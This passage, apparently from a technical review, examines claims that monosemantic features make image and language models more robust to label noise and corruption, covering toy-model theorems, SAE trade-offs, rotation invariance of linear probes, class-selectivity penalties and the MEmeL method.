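The monosemantic network's clean score is the limit set by its missing concepts. It keeps only 20 of the 40 concepts, and the strongest concept is among those 20 half the time, so no classifier could do much better than 50%. The polysemantic network beats this limit because it has some information about more than 20 concepts.

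Monosemanticity and the number of concepts therefore change together, and either could explain the results under noise. Wrong labels make the classifier's weights less accurate, and small errors in the weights are more likely to change the answer when concepts already interfere with each other. That would be a real benefit of avoiding superposition. But the monosemantic network also has an easier task, because it represents only half the classes.

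The number of dimensions, at least, can't explain the difference. Both versions of h vary in at most 20 independent directions, so the classifiers have the same number of directions in which to fit wrong labels.

A better experiment would include a third network that keeps the same 20 concepts as the monosemantic one but mixes them across its coordinates. It would also vary the number of concepts in the monosemantic network. If that network did better under noise with 15 concepts than with 20, keeping fewer concepts would itself help.

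It's also unclear how Zhang and colleagues got two kinds of network from what they describe as one training objective. Each concept is present 80% of the time, and Elhage and colleagues found no superposition when features were present most of the time. The paper's code repository, PKU-ML's *Monosemanticity-Robustness*, lists commands for the image experiments but none for the toy model.

### The theorems depend on the scale of the features

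For their theorems, Zhang and colleagues reduce the toy model to two concepts, x₁ and x₂, and one dimension. The label is 1 if x₁ is greater than x₂ and 0 otherwise. The monosemantic feature is x₁ and the polysemantic one is x₁ − x₂. They compare the two by

J = Δμ / (σ₀σ₁)

where Δμ is the distance between the feature's averages in the two classes, and σ₀ and σ₁ are its standard deviations within them. A higher J is supposed to mean that a linear classifier can separate the classes more easily. They prove that x₁ − x₂ has the higher J with clean labels, that label noise lowers its J by a larger proportion, and that x₁ overtakes it when at least 25% of the labels are wrong.

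But J depends on the feature's units. Doubling a feature doubles Δμ, σ₀ and σ₁, so J halves. The classes are no harder to separate, though, because a classifier can halve its weight on that feature. The comparison is therefore biased against x₁ − x₂, which ranges from −1 to 1, while x₁ ranges only from 0 to 1.

Dividing by √(σ₀σ₁) instead gives a measure that doesn't depend on scale. The following figures are a new calculation from the paper's means and variances, not results that Zhang and colleagues report. (They also correct a slip in the paper's variance formula, where two weights that should add up to 1 don't. With the correction, J's crossover is at about 24% noise.)

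| Wrong labels | J, x₁ | J, x₁ − x₂ | Δμ/√(σ₀σ₁), x₁ | Δμ/√(σ₀σ₁), x₁ − x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6.20 | 10.16 | 1.59 | 2.76 |
| 30% | 1.62 | 1.56 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

On the scale-free measure, the crossover disappears. The polysemantic feature stays ahead at every noise rate below 50%, by at least 30%.

The same is true of their result for noisy inputs. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation λ added to both concepts, J favors x₁ once λ reaches 0.55. At that point, the scale-free measure is 0.67 for x₁ and 0.91 for x₁ − x₂, and it remains lower for x₁ however large λ gets.

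We can also skip such measures and calculate how accurate a classifier could be. Since the label is 1 exactly when x₁ − x₂ is positive, a classifier that thresholds x₁ − x₂ at zero is always right. With x₁ alone, the best rule is to answer 1 when x₁ is above 0.375, which is right 77% of the time.

Wrong labels don't change these limits. If a share η of the labels is flipped at random, then

P(noisy label is 1) = η + (1 − 2η) · P(true label is 1)

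for any value of the feature. When η is below 50%, the left side is above one half exactly when the true probability is. So the best threshold stays where it was, and with enough data x₁ − x₂ still allows 100% accuracy and x₁ only 77%.

One part of the theorem survives the change of measure. At 30% noise, x₁ keeps 32% of its original separation, while x₁ − x₂ keeps only 25%. But this is mostly because x₁ − x₂ had more to lose. Take two equally common classes in which a feature has the same standard deviation σ, and let d = Δμ/σ. With label noise, the separation becomes

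d′ = (1 − 2η) d / √(1 + η(1 − η) d²)

At 30% noise, a feature with d = 1 keeps 36% of its separation and a feature with d = 3 keeps 24%. Features that separate the classes better lose a larger share of that separation, whether or not they are monosemantic. A perfectly monosemantic feature that always matched the label would lose the most.

Monosemantic features could still have an advantage with limited data, where a classifier may set its threshold badly. In this example, a classifier that uses x₁ − x₂ would need a threshold above 0.33 or below −0.27 to do worse than the best classifier that uses x₁. An advantage is more plausible with many features, when a probe has to estimate thousands of weights from mislabeled pictures and might do better without the less useful features. The theorems don't cover that case because they compare averages and variances over the whole distribution rather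 than in a finite training set.

The example is also a strange test of monosemanticity. The label depends equally on both concepts, but the monosemantic feature responds to only one of them. The "polysemantic" feature indicates which concept is stronger, which is exactly what the task requires, so it could reasonably be called the monosemantic one here.

### The trade-off in sparse autoencoders

An obvious way to rule out capacity is to compare two SAEs that are equally sparse and reconstruct their inputs equally well, but differ in monosemanticity. A theoretical result from 2026 shows that this is sometimes impossible. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe an SAE by three numbers:

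- the rate R, which is the average number of active units
- the distortion D, which is the average squared reconstruction error
- the polysemanticity P, which is the average over units of 1 − (the largest squared cosine between the unit's direction and any true concept's direction)

P is zero if every unit points along a single concept. A unit that points halfway between two concepts at right angles contributes 0.5.

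They prove that, for a fixed limit on distortion, tightening the limit on polysemanticity can't lower the minimum achievable rate. Any SAE that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one, so tightening only removes options. For the same reason, tightening can't lower the minimum distortion at a given rate.

Suppose that cows and grass each appear in 30% of pictures, always together. One unit for "cow and grass" can represent both perfectly with an average of 0.3 active units per picture. Separate units need an average of 0.6. If only one unit may be active at a time, the separate units also average 0.3, but they miss one of the two concepts whenever the pair appears, so the distortion is 0.3.

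In both monosemantic cases, R + D = 0.6, the average number of concepts per picture. Mencattini and colleagues prove that R + D equals this average for every monosemantic SAE, under the strong assumptions that concepts are either present or absent, that their directions are at right angles, and that each unit stands for a simple sum of concepts. Polysemantic SAEs can have a lower R + D when concepts often occur together.

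Their experiment on artificial data was less restrictive, with 20 concepts in six dimensions, so the directions had to overlap. They trained SAEs with limits of one to eight active units and various penalties on polysemanticity. Again, the more monosemantic SAEs needed more active units or had larger reconstruction errors.

The theorem says only that the cost can't be negative, and Mencattini and colleagues note that it can be zero for some data. So whether a clean comparison is possible depends on the case:

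- If the cost is positive and both SAEs are as good as possible for their level of polysemanticity, we can't match them on both sparsity and reconstruction. If we match them on sparsity, the more monosemantic one loses more information, and this might be why it resists wrong labels.
- If the cost is zero, as when concepts rarely occur together and the SAE has enough units, we can match them on both.
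- If the polysemantic SAE is worse than it needs to be, we can also match them, because a monosemantic SAE may be able to do equally well.

The last case is probably common, since training rarely finds the best possible SAE. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty that made units more coherent with the same limit on active units and about equally good reconstruction, which suggests that the original SAE had room for improvement. Researchers could also create such room on purpose by stopping the polysemantic SAE's training early, when its reconstruction error matches the other SAE's.

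Researchers would still need a way to check that monosemanticity differs, because nobody knows the true concepts in a real network. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine existing scores on SAEs for Gemma, a language model from Google. They compared pairs in which one SAE was at least as good as the other on both sparsity and reconstruction, and better on at least one. Their theory predicts that the better SAE should be more polysemantic. No score clearly followed this prediction, and automated interpretability scoring contradicted it in 89% of pairs. But the theorem behind the prediction applies only to SAEs that are as good as possible for their level of polysemanticity. A real SAE could be worse on both measures just because it trained badly or has fewer units, so the scores may be better than this test suggests.

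### Controls matched for capacity

The simplest control for lost information is to train a probe on the SAE's reconstruction, f̂(x) = Dz + b, instead of its units, z. Zhang and colleagues' SAE has 2,048 units and 2,048 inputs, so D is square. If D is invertible, we can recover z exactly from f̂(x), so the two carry the same information and a linear probe can compute the same functions from either. But the reconstruction, like the original features, has few zeros and many meanings per coordinate.

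If a probe on the reconstruction f̂(x) also reached about 46% at 90% noise, the SAE would be helping mainly by removing information. If it stayed near 35%, lost information alone couldn't explain the gain, and the form of the features would matter. Even then, the gain might not depend on what the features mean, because z and f̂(x) can differ in how strongly they vary in each direction.

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, show why this matters. They analyze a linear probe that minimizes squared error plus a penalty of strength β on the weights. Let F be the matrix of training features, with one row per picture, and let sᵢ be its singular values, which measure how strongly the features vary in each independent direction. If we add random noise of variance σ² to the labels of n pictures, the average squared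 error that it causes in the probe's predictions is

(σ²/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + β))²

Each direction adds almost 1 to the sum if its singular value is large and almost nothing if it is small. The sum is therefore a kind of effective dimension. If one representation has 400 strong directions and another has 100, the first lets in about four times as much noise.

According to Xue and colleagues, ordinary contrastive features do well with wrong labels because they have one strong direction for each natural group of pictures, and these directions line up with the true labels. They prove that, in an ideal case with 100 equally large classes, a probe can predict the true label of every training picture even when up to 99% of the labels are wrong. The proof doesn't require neurons with a single meaning. Real features fall well short of this ideal, so an SAE or NCL could be helping by bringing them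 closer to it.

To match effective dimension, researchers should first rescale the features to the same overall size and compute the sum for each representation. If the SAE's sum is lower, they can use principal component analysis to keep only the strongest directions of the ordinary features, choosing the number of directions so that the sums match. Raising β for the ordinary features isn't a good substitute because, if all directions are equally strong, a higher β shrinks every score by the same factor, which lowers the sum but leaves the predictions the same. If the SAE's effective dimension is higher than that of the ordinary features, this version of the capacity explanation fails without further testing.

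Other controls would isolate the ReLUs:

| Method | Control | What it separates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCL | Train a probe on ordinary features f in the form (ReLU(f), ReLU(−f)) | Zeros and non-negative values from lost information |
| NCL | Pretrain an ordinary network with a narrower projector, matched for effective dimension | Fewer strong directions from non-negative training |
| MonoLoRA | Remove only the outermost ReLU | Updates that can only raise outputs from sparse updates |

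Splitting f into ReLU(f) and ReLU(−f) keeps all the information, because f = ReLU(f) − ReLU(−f), yet half of the resulting values are zero. A probe can still compute anything from them that it could from f. If the probe became more robust, reduced capacity couldn't be the reason.

Matching on effective dimension would hide a real effect if monosemanticity works by reducing capacity. For example, giving each class its own neuron might remove weak directions that a probe would otherwise use to memorize labels, which would make effective dimension a mediator. Researchers should therefore report results with and without matching, along with how well the strongest directions align with the true labels. If two representations have the same effective dimension, the one better aligned with the true labels should still do better, and monosemantic training might be one way to improve that alignment.

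## Does it matter to a linear classifier whether features line up with neurons?

It usually doesn't matter to a linear classifier whether features line up with neurons. A linear probe trained with ordinary gradient descent makes the same predictions whether each concept has its own neuron or a rotation has spread every concept over all the neurons. If Zhang and colleagues trained their probes this way, alignment with neurons can't be the reason monosemantic features did better with wrong labels.

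In a perfectly monosemantic representation f, one coordinate responds only to dogs, another only to boats, and so on. If we multiply f by a random orthogonal matrix R, each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones, so it responds to dogs, boats and everything else. But (Rf)·(Rf′) = f·f′ for any two pictures with representations f and f′, so all lengths, distances and angles stay the same. No information is lost, because multiplying by Rᵀ recovers f.

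### Rotating a real network

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took a layer of 256 units from an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and compared each unit with a large set of labeled concepts, such as objects, textures and colors. For each unit, they marked the parts of the pictures where its activation was in the top 0.5%. If those parts overlapped enough with the pixels labeled "lamp", for example, they counted the unit as a lamp detector.

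A random rotation cut the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Earlier work had suggested instead that random combinations of units were as meaningful as the units themselves.

Bau and colleagues also point out that the rotated layer has exactly the same discriminative power. This follows algebraically because, if the rest of the network computes g(f), then g(Rᵀr) produces the same outputs from the rotated representation r = Rf.

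A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeated the full rotation on AlexNets trained on two other datasets and again found far fewer interpretable units. No one seems to have published a repeat on modern networks, so the 80% may not be typical, although the algebra holds for any network.

However, it shows only that an equally good classifier exists for the rotated features. When 90% of the labels are wrong, the result depends on which classifier training finds.

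### Why training finds the same classifier

Let w_c be the probe's weights for class c. With learning rate η and weight decay (also called an L2 penalty) of strength λ, each step of gradient descent is

w_c ← (1 − ηλ) w_c − η Σᵢ (pᵢ_c − yᵢ_c) fᵢ

where p and y are the probabilities and training labels, as before, and i runs over the pictures. Now train a second probe, with weights v_c, on the rotated features Rfᵢ. At every step, v_c = R w_c:

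1. Both probes start with all weights at zero, and R0 = 0.
2. If v_c = R w_c at some step, then v_c·(Rf) = w_cᵀRᵀRf = w_c·f. The two probes give every picture the same scores and therefore the same probabilities.
3. The second probe's next weights are then (1 − ηλ) R w_c − η Σᵢ (pᵢ_c − yᵢ_c) Rfᵢ, which is R times the first probe's next weights.

So the two probes agree on every picture at every step, including pictures they haven't seen. The proof doesn't assume that the labels are right, so it applies equally at 0% and 90% label noise. It also covers altered test pictures, because R multiplies whatever the frozen network outputs. The probes still agree if λ is zero, if training stops early, or if it uses momentum (a running average of past steps) or small batches, as long as both probes see the same batches.

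In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) proved the same thing for the end of training. Ng calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input never changes the prediction. Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, has this property with an L2 penalty. Ng also lists it as invariant without a penalty, provided there is a single best solution.

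Random starting weights make little difference. If they come from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, the two probes' predictions have the same distribution, though individual runs differ. Other starting distributions can make the two probes' prediction distributions differ slightly, but the effect should be small after long training because a linear probe's loss has no separate local minima to get stuck in.

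### An example with three pictures

Suppose the first coordinate responds only to dogs and the second only to boats. The matrix R with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) rotates the features by about 53°. A probe learns from three pictures, one of them mislabeled, and a positive score means "dog". These are the scores after one step with a learning rate of 1 and no weight decay:

| Picture | Training label | Original features | Rotated features | Score, original | Score, rotated |
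| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear dog | dog | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Boat | boat | (0, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Faint dog | boat (wrong) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The probe starts by giving each picture a probability of one half, so the step adds half the feature vector of each picture labeled "dog" to the weights and subtracts half the feature vector of each picture labeled "boat". The weights become (0.5, −1) on the original features and (1.1, −0.2) on the rotated ones. The two probes give identical scores, and both correctly classify the mislabeled picture as a dog.

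### What this means for the noisy-label results

If the probes were trained with ordinary gradient descent, a new probe trained on randomly rotated NCL features would keep the 13.6-point advantage at 90% label noise. The rotation would leave almost no values at zero, so the features' semantic consistency would fall to about 1%, the same as for ordinary features. Likewise, if some rotation of the ordinary features gave every concept its own neuron, the probe's accuracy wouldn't improve.

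The same reasoning applies to the finding that correctly classified pictures tend to activate more class-consistent coordinates. After a rotation, the probe would still classify the same pictures correctly, but there would no longer be a boathouse coordinate.

Rotation also removes the zeros, so activation sparsity can help such a probe only through the geometry that comes with it. For example, two pictures with no active units in common have a dot product of zero both before and after rotation. The remaining candidate explanations are all properties that rotation preserves, such as how large the features are, how many strong directions they have, and how well those directions separate the classes.

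NCL does change some of these properties. Wang and colleagues searched for the 10 pictures most similar to a given picture, using the angle between their representations, and scored how well the results matched that picture's class. NCL scored 14.2 and ordinary features 10.9. Rotation doesn't affect angles, so NCL must do more than line features up with neurons.

In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, they trained networks to match pictures of the same class and measured how much the features varied in each independent direction. The variation became small before the tenth direction for ordinary features, but for NCL it dropped sharply only after the tenth, which fits the 10 classes. This is close to the ideal Xue and colleagues describe, with one strong direction for each group of pictures. NCL therefore had more strong directions than ordinary features, which counts against the idea that it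 works by reducing capacity. But these networks learned from class labels, unlike the ones in the label-noise tests.

### Did the probes use ordinary gradient descent?

It probably does, but the published descriptions don't give enough detail to be sure. Zhang and colleagues don't name the optimizer or say whether they normalized the features. Their code builds on solo-learn, a library for self-supervised learning, according to its README. Wang and colleagues, whose earlier code builds on the same version of solo-learn, describe their probes as using SimCLR's default settings.

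Probes of this kind are commonly trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch. *VICRegL* (2022), a paper on self-supervised learning, uses SGD for its linear probes and describes its procedure as common practice. If the probes are trained with SGD and individual coordinates are not normalized, the argument applies to all the probe results, for both wrong labels and altered pictures.

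### When the neurons' axes do matter

The argument would fail for Adam, another popular optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients, so the result depends on the choice of coordinates. Its first step moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. In the example above, with a learning rate of 1, the weights become (1, −1) for both versions of the features. The clear dog then scores 2 with the original features and −0.4 with the rotated ones, so the probe trained on the rotated features classifies it as a boat.

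Normalizing each coordinate separately also depends on the axes. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1. Dividing each by its standard deviation makes the variance equal in all directions. If the features are first rotated by 45°, both coordinates have a variance of 2.5, so normalizing shrinks them equally, and one direction still has four times the variance of the other.

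An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, is an exception because it can favor features that line up with neurons. It tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so it works well when a few coordinates contain everything the classifier needs. Ng proved that the number of training examples it requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. For any rotationally invariant method, some problems require a number of examples at least proportional to the number of inputs, even if a single input determines the label.

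Ng trained classifiers on 100 examples in which only one input mattered, and added up to about 1,000 irrelevant inputs. As the number of inputs grew, the error rate with an L2 penalty rapidly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the error rate with an L1 penalty stayed very low.

So monosemantic neurons could protect a classifier from overfitting if its training method can exploit them. An L1 probe might rely on the boathouse neuron and drop hundreds of others that would only help it memorize wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues don't report trying an L1 probe. The benefit might be smaller for their probes than for Ng's classifiers, because their probes had far more training pictures per input.

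Alignment also helps when discarding coordinates. Wang and colleagues kept the 512 of NCL's 2,048 coordinates with the highest average activation, and probe accuracy stayed at 68.9%. With 512 random coordinates, it fell to 64.3%. But accuracy with ordinary features fell only 0.3 points under the same selection rule, so this is a weak argument for monosemanticity if accuracy is all that matters.

The rotation argument doesn't apply to fine-tuning, because the network's nonlinear functions act on each neuron separately. In the example, a ReLU turns the boat's rotated features, (−1.6, 1.2), into (0, 1.2), but it would leave the original (0, 2) unchanged. The non-negative loss and MonoLoRA both use ReLUs in this way, so the argument doesn't explain away the 13-point gain from non-negative fine-tuning at 90% label noise, or any of the MonoLoRA results.

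A nonlinear layer doesn't always make the axes matter, though. Ng also counts neural networks trained by backpropagation as rotationally invariant, if their starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Such a network, trained from scratch on frozen features, would do equally well on average if we rotated the features first.

### The missing control

Researchers could test this with a few lines of code by multiplying the frozen SAE or NCL features by a random orthogonal matrix and retraining the same probe. This would nearly isolate the effect of alignment, because it preserves the information, distances and strength of every direction, although it also removes the zeros. Zhang and colleagues don't report this control. Their theorems don't replace it, because they compare x₁ with x₁ − x₂, which contain different information, whereas a rotation would keep both concepts.

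If the probe uses plain SGD, the two accuracies should match almost exactly. If it uses Adam or normalizes each coordinate, the gap would measure how much of the gain depends on the axes. If accuracy under label noise fell steadily as the neurons lost their meanings under partial rotations like those of Bau and colleagues, that would be good evidence that alignment helps such a probe.

Even with a match, monosemanticity could still have played a part in pretraining. NCL's constraint acts while the network learns, and neurons that specialize early might lead it to separate the classes better. Rotating the finished features wouldn't undo that, so researchers would have to change the training itself to test this possibility.

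### Separable directions in any basis

Defenders could also reply that a representation is monosemantic if each concept has its own direction and the directions barely overlap, even if they don't line up with neurons. Rotation preserves the angles between directions, so the argument doesn't count against this version of the claim. The claim is also plausible in this form, since interference between directions could make a probe more sensitive to noise.

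Zhang and colleagues didn't test that claim, because semantic consistency is measured one coordinate at a time. A measure of separable directions should give the same score before and after a rotation. One option is to find the direction that best represents each concept and calculate the cosines between these directions. Rotating the pentagon of five features, for example, wouldn't change any of these cosines.

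Ordinary contrastive features might do quite well on such a measure. Nobody knows how much less overlap SAE and NCL features have, if any.

The new claim could also become trivial. If the concepts are the classes the probe predicts, "separable directions" means little more than that the classes are easy to tell apart, which obviously helps a classifier. Researchers could avoid this by measuring overlap between other concepts, such as colors, textures and object parts, and checking whether that overlap predicts robustness among representations that separate the classes equally well.

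## What happens when monosemanticity is turned up or down on purpose?

Researchers have improved networks both by discouraging monosemanticity during training and by encouraging it. Besides the teams behind NCL and MonoLoss, three teams have tried to change monosemanticity directly, each using a different measure of it. Only one of the three tested robustness in the sense used here, and it found that networks were more robust to corrupted images when their units were less selective for particular classes.

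### One penalty, two signs

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, trained image classifiers to minimize

loss = cross-entropy − α S

where S is the network's average class selectivity index. A unit scores 1 on this index if it responds to only one class, and 0 if it responds equally to all of them. With a positive α, training rewards selective units. With a negative α, it penalizes them. The term covers every convolutional layer but not the output layer, which has to be selective to name a class.

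They used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random seeds, or five for ResNet-50. They then tested the networks on corrupted versions of the two datasets, with each type of corruption at five levels of severity.

Lowering selectivity improved accuracy on corrupted images. ResNet-18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images rose from 13.5% with ordinary training to 17% at α = −2. Accuracy improved on all 15 types of corruption for ResNet-18, 14 of 15 for ResNet-50, and 14 of 19 for ResNet-20. Raising selectivity made little difference up to α = 1 and lowered accuracy beyond that.

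This 3.5-point gain is larger than NCL's 1.9-point gain on corrupted pictures, and it came from making networks less selective rather than more. But robustness to adversarial attacks increased with selectivity. So even with one measure of selectivity and one method of changing it, whether selectivity helps depends on the kind of robustness.

### Did the networks just become more accurate?

Reducing selectivity also improved accuracy on ordinary pictures, up to a point. In a companion paper, *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), ResNet-18's accuracy on clean Tiny ImageNet pictures rose from 51.6% to 53.6% at α = −1, as average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was back to about where it started. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy further.

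This can't explain the whole gain under corruption. An ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted pictures was about 26% of its clean accuracy (13.5/51.6). At α = −2, clean accuracy was no higher than 53.6%, so the ratio was at least 32% (17/53.6). This calculation is rough because it combines results from two papers and the corrupted test set uses different photographs from the clean one.

Leavitt and Morcos made the same correction by dividing each network's corrupted accuracy by its clean accuracy. The advantage of low selectivity remained, but on fewer corruptions. In an earlier workshop version, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), lower selectivity helped ResNet-18 on all 15 corruptions before the correction and on 12 after it.

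Dividing by clean accuracy also made very selective ResNet-18s look fairly robust. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to a floor effect. These networks do so badly on clean pictures that they have little accuracy left to lose.

### Dead units and hidden selectivity

The companion paper has several controls that most of this literature lacks. They concern clean accuracy, but they help establish what the penalty did to the networks.

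Rewarding selectivity might have lowered accuracy simply by killing units. A ReLU unit that stops responding to every training picture gets no training signal and never recovers, so the network loses capacity. ResNet-20 did have many dead units at high positive α. Leavitt and Morcos retrained it with leaky ReLUs, which let a small signal through when the input is negative. No units died, but accuracy still collapsed as selectivity rose. ResNet-18 didn't have the dead-unit problem to begin with.

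Sparsity was another possible explanation, since a unit can get a high index by staying silent on nearly all pictures. But at α = 0.7, where accuracy had already dropped, most units were still active on at least 80% of the pictures. Researchers can therefore raise a measure of class-specific meaning without adding many zeros, whereas SAEs and NCL don't separate class-specific meaning from sparsity.

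The last worry was that a network could satisfy a penalty on selective units just by rotating its selective directions off the axes. Leavitt and Morcos checked this in two ways:

- They compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, a measure of similarity that ignores rotations. Networks trained with and without the penalty differed more than networks trained with the same penalty and different seeds. So the penalty did more than rotate the representation.
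- They searched each layer for the rotation that made its coordinates as selective as possible. The stronger the penalty, the less selectivity they could recover.

The second check is more direct, because two representations can differ in many ways unrelated to selectivity. An important exception is the last two convolutional layers, where the recoverable selectivity was almost the same with and without the penalty. These layers may therefore have kept their selective directions and just moved them off the axes.

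### What the two signs control for

Any extra term in the loss changes training, because it adds gradients, competes with the main objective and may slow down fitting. If these effects were enough to make networks robust, the selectivity penalty should have helped with both positive and negative values of α, but only one sign improved accuracy under corruption. By contrast, HINT and SCR failed a similar test, because systems did equally well when researchers trained them to look at irrelevant parts of the picture.

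Slower training is also an unlikely explanation. ResNet-18 took 35 epochs to get within 5% of its best accuracy without the penalty and up to 51 with it. But for every network, Leavitt and Morcos used the weights from the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, so the ordinary networks weren't disadvantaged by training too long.

Turning selectivity both up and down doesn't control for side effects that reverse along with it, such as changes in dimensionality. Leavitt and Morcos counted how many independent directions it took to capture 95% of the variation in each layer. In the early layers of ResNet-18, less selective networks needed more directions. Perhaps these networks resisted corruption because they spread information over more directions, and the selectivity of individual units didn't matter.

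Rare firing could be another. The penalty uses the selectivity index within each training batch, and ResNet-18's batches of 4,096 pictures contain only about 20 from each class. Imagine a unit that fires on a random 1% of pictures. It will usually fire on two of the 20 pictures in some class, or 10%, compared with about 1% of the rest. Its index in that batch will be

(0.098 − 0.0096) / (0.098 + 0.0096) ≈ 0.8

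even though it has no preference for any class. A negative α therefore discourages units from firing rarely, whatever they respond to. The effect may be small in practice, because the index uses a unit's average activation over the whole picture, which is seldom zero. Leavitt and Morcos could settle this by reporting the share of zeros at each negative α.

Selectivity also has more room to rise than to fall, since its average starts at 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fairer comparison would match networks by how much their selectivity changed.

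### Does robustness also change selectivity?

Leavitt and Morcos also tried the reverse experiment. They trained networks with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each picture and trains the network to give consistent answers to them. This lowered average selectivity about as much as setting α to between −0.1 and −0.2. Adversarial training raised selectivity, and stronger versions raised it more.

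They concluded that causation runs in both directions. That's plausible, but AugMix is itself a fat-handed intervention. It changes both the training images and the loss, and either change could lower selectivity directly. AugMix would then cause both robustness and low selectivity, without either affecting the other.

Still, if training for robustness can change how selective units are, the correlations between monosemantic units and robustness in the rest of the literature might exist because robustness training changed the units, rather than because the units made the networks robust.

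### Class selectivity isn't monosemanticity

The selectivity index, like other measures based on class labels, underestimates the monosemanticity of units that respond to a single feature other than a class. For example, a detector of vertical edges will score close to 0.

The opposite mistake is just as easy. Suppose that a unit responds equally to boathouses and jeans and to none of the other 198 classes. Its average activation is 1 on boathouses and 1/199 on the remaining classes taken together, so its index is

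(1 − 0.005) / (1 + 0.005) ≈ 0.99

This unit is clearly polysemantic, but it gets almost the highest possible score. Lowering class selectivity might therefore remove polysemantic units, or replace class detectors with detectors of more general features such as fur or wheels. Either change could make a network more monosemantic.

Leavitt and Morcos also applied the penalty to only the first three or only the last three layers, and the effects on clean accuracy were similar. So the problem may not be worst in the early layers, even though general features are most useful there and a reward for class selectivity might prevent units from learning them.

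Defenders of monosemanticity can reasonably say that the selectivity experiments tested something else, but semantic consistency, the measure behind Zhang and colleagues' image results, also depends on class labels. It would give the edge detector the lowest possible score, while the unit that responds to boathouses and jeans would score 50%, far above the 12.3% average for NCL. Anyone who rejects the selectivity results because of the measure should be about as cautious with the results that favor monosemanticity.

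The two sets of results don't directly conflict. Leavitt and Morcos trained whole networks with correct labels and tested them on corrupted pictures. Zhang and colleagues' largest gains came from training with wrong labels, and nobody has tried the selectivity penalty in that setting.

### Inhibiting neurons that stand out

Some studies suggest that monosemantic neurons are rarer in larger language models. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) guessed that this is part of why larger models perform better, so they tried to reduce monosemanticity in existing models while fine-tuning them. (They are not the team that developed NCL.)

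The MEmeL method scores neurons on the Monosemantic Scale, which is high when a neuron's activation is far from its own average. In each treated layer, MEmeL finds the highest-scoring neuron and passes its average value to the next layer instead of its actual value. The rest of the network then has to compute its output without that neuron's signal.

The difficulty is making the neuron itself less extreme. Suppose that a neuron usually has a value of 1 but reaches 7 for pictures of cats. The network needs the 7 to recognize cats, but the next layer now receives a 1. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of doing the replacement:

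- **Naive (a)** passes on a constant 1. No training signal gets back to the neuron, so it doesn't learn to respond less.
- **Naive (b)** passes on the neuron's value minus a constant 6. Training tries to raise the resulting 1, and so pushes the neuron from 7 towards 8.
- **Reverse Deactivation**, the version in MEmeL, passes on a constant 8 minus the neuron's value. Training again tries to raise the 1, but this time it has to push the neuron from 7 towards 6.

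Naive (b) and Reverse Deactivation make a good controlled comparison because they replace the same kind of neuron with the same value and differ only in the sign of the signal sent back to it.

Wang and colleagues applied these methods to four of the 12 layers of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of language tests. The average scores were:

| Method | GLUE average |
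| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 79.6 |
| Naive (a) | 79.6 |
| Naive (b) | 79.8 |
| MEmeL | 80.2 |
| MEmeL, tuned | 80.5 |

Wang and colleagues took the score for ordinary fine-tuning from the original BERT paper rather than running it themselves. This probably matters little, because naive (a) got the same average in their own set-up.

MEmeL's average score is 0.4 points higher than naive (b)'s, but most of that difference comes from CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. MEmeL scored 54.5 on it and naive (b) scored 51.8. Without CoLA, the average difference is about 0.1 points. CoLA's training set is small, so scores on it can vary a lot from one run to the next.

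The tuned version's results deserve less weight because Wang and colleagues chose how many neurons to inhibit and how strongly from a grid of 25 combinations, while the baseline had no comparable extra search. They also used the tuned version for their significance tests, which gave p-values of 0.02 for GLUE, 0.07 for ImageNet and 0.06 for rainfall forecasting.

### Did the score fall, and did that matter?

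Wang and colleagues checked whether the methods changed the Monosemantic Scale as intended, but in Swin-B, an image classifier, rather than in BERT. They recorded the scores of 10,000 neurons, updated the network, and ran the same inputs through it again.

| Method | Average change in score per update | Swin-B accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −0.003% | 85.1 |
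| Naive (a) | +0.017% | 84.6 |
| Naive (b) | +0.044% | 85.1 |
| MEmeL | −0.013% | 85.1 |

Wang and colleagues correctly predicted the signs of the changes, and they attribute the changes' tiny size to the low learning rate. Small changes could add up over thousands of updates, or later updates on other pictures could undo them. We can't tell from the measurement which happened.

Naive (b) raised the score and MEmeL lowered it, but both ended at exactly the accuracy of the ordinary network. This is the only network for which the paper reports both score and accuracy, and it doesn't support the idea that lowering the score improves performance. On two smaller versions of Swin, MEmeL gained 0.2 points each over the ordinary network, but naive (b) gained 0.1 on one and 0.2 on the other.

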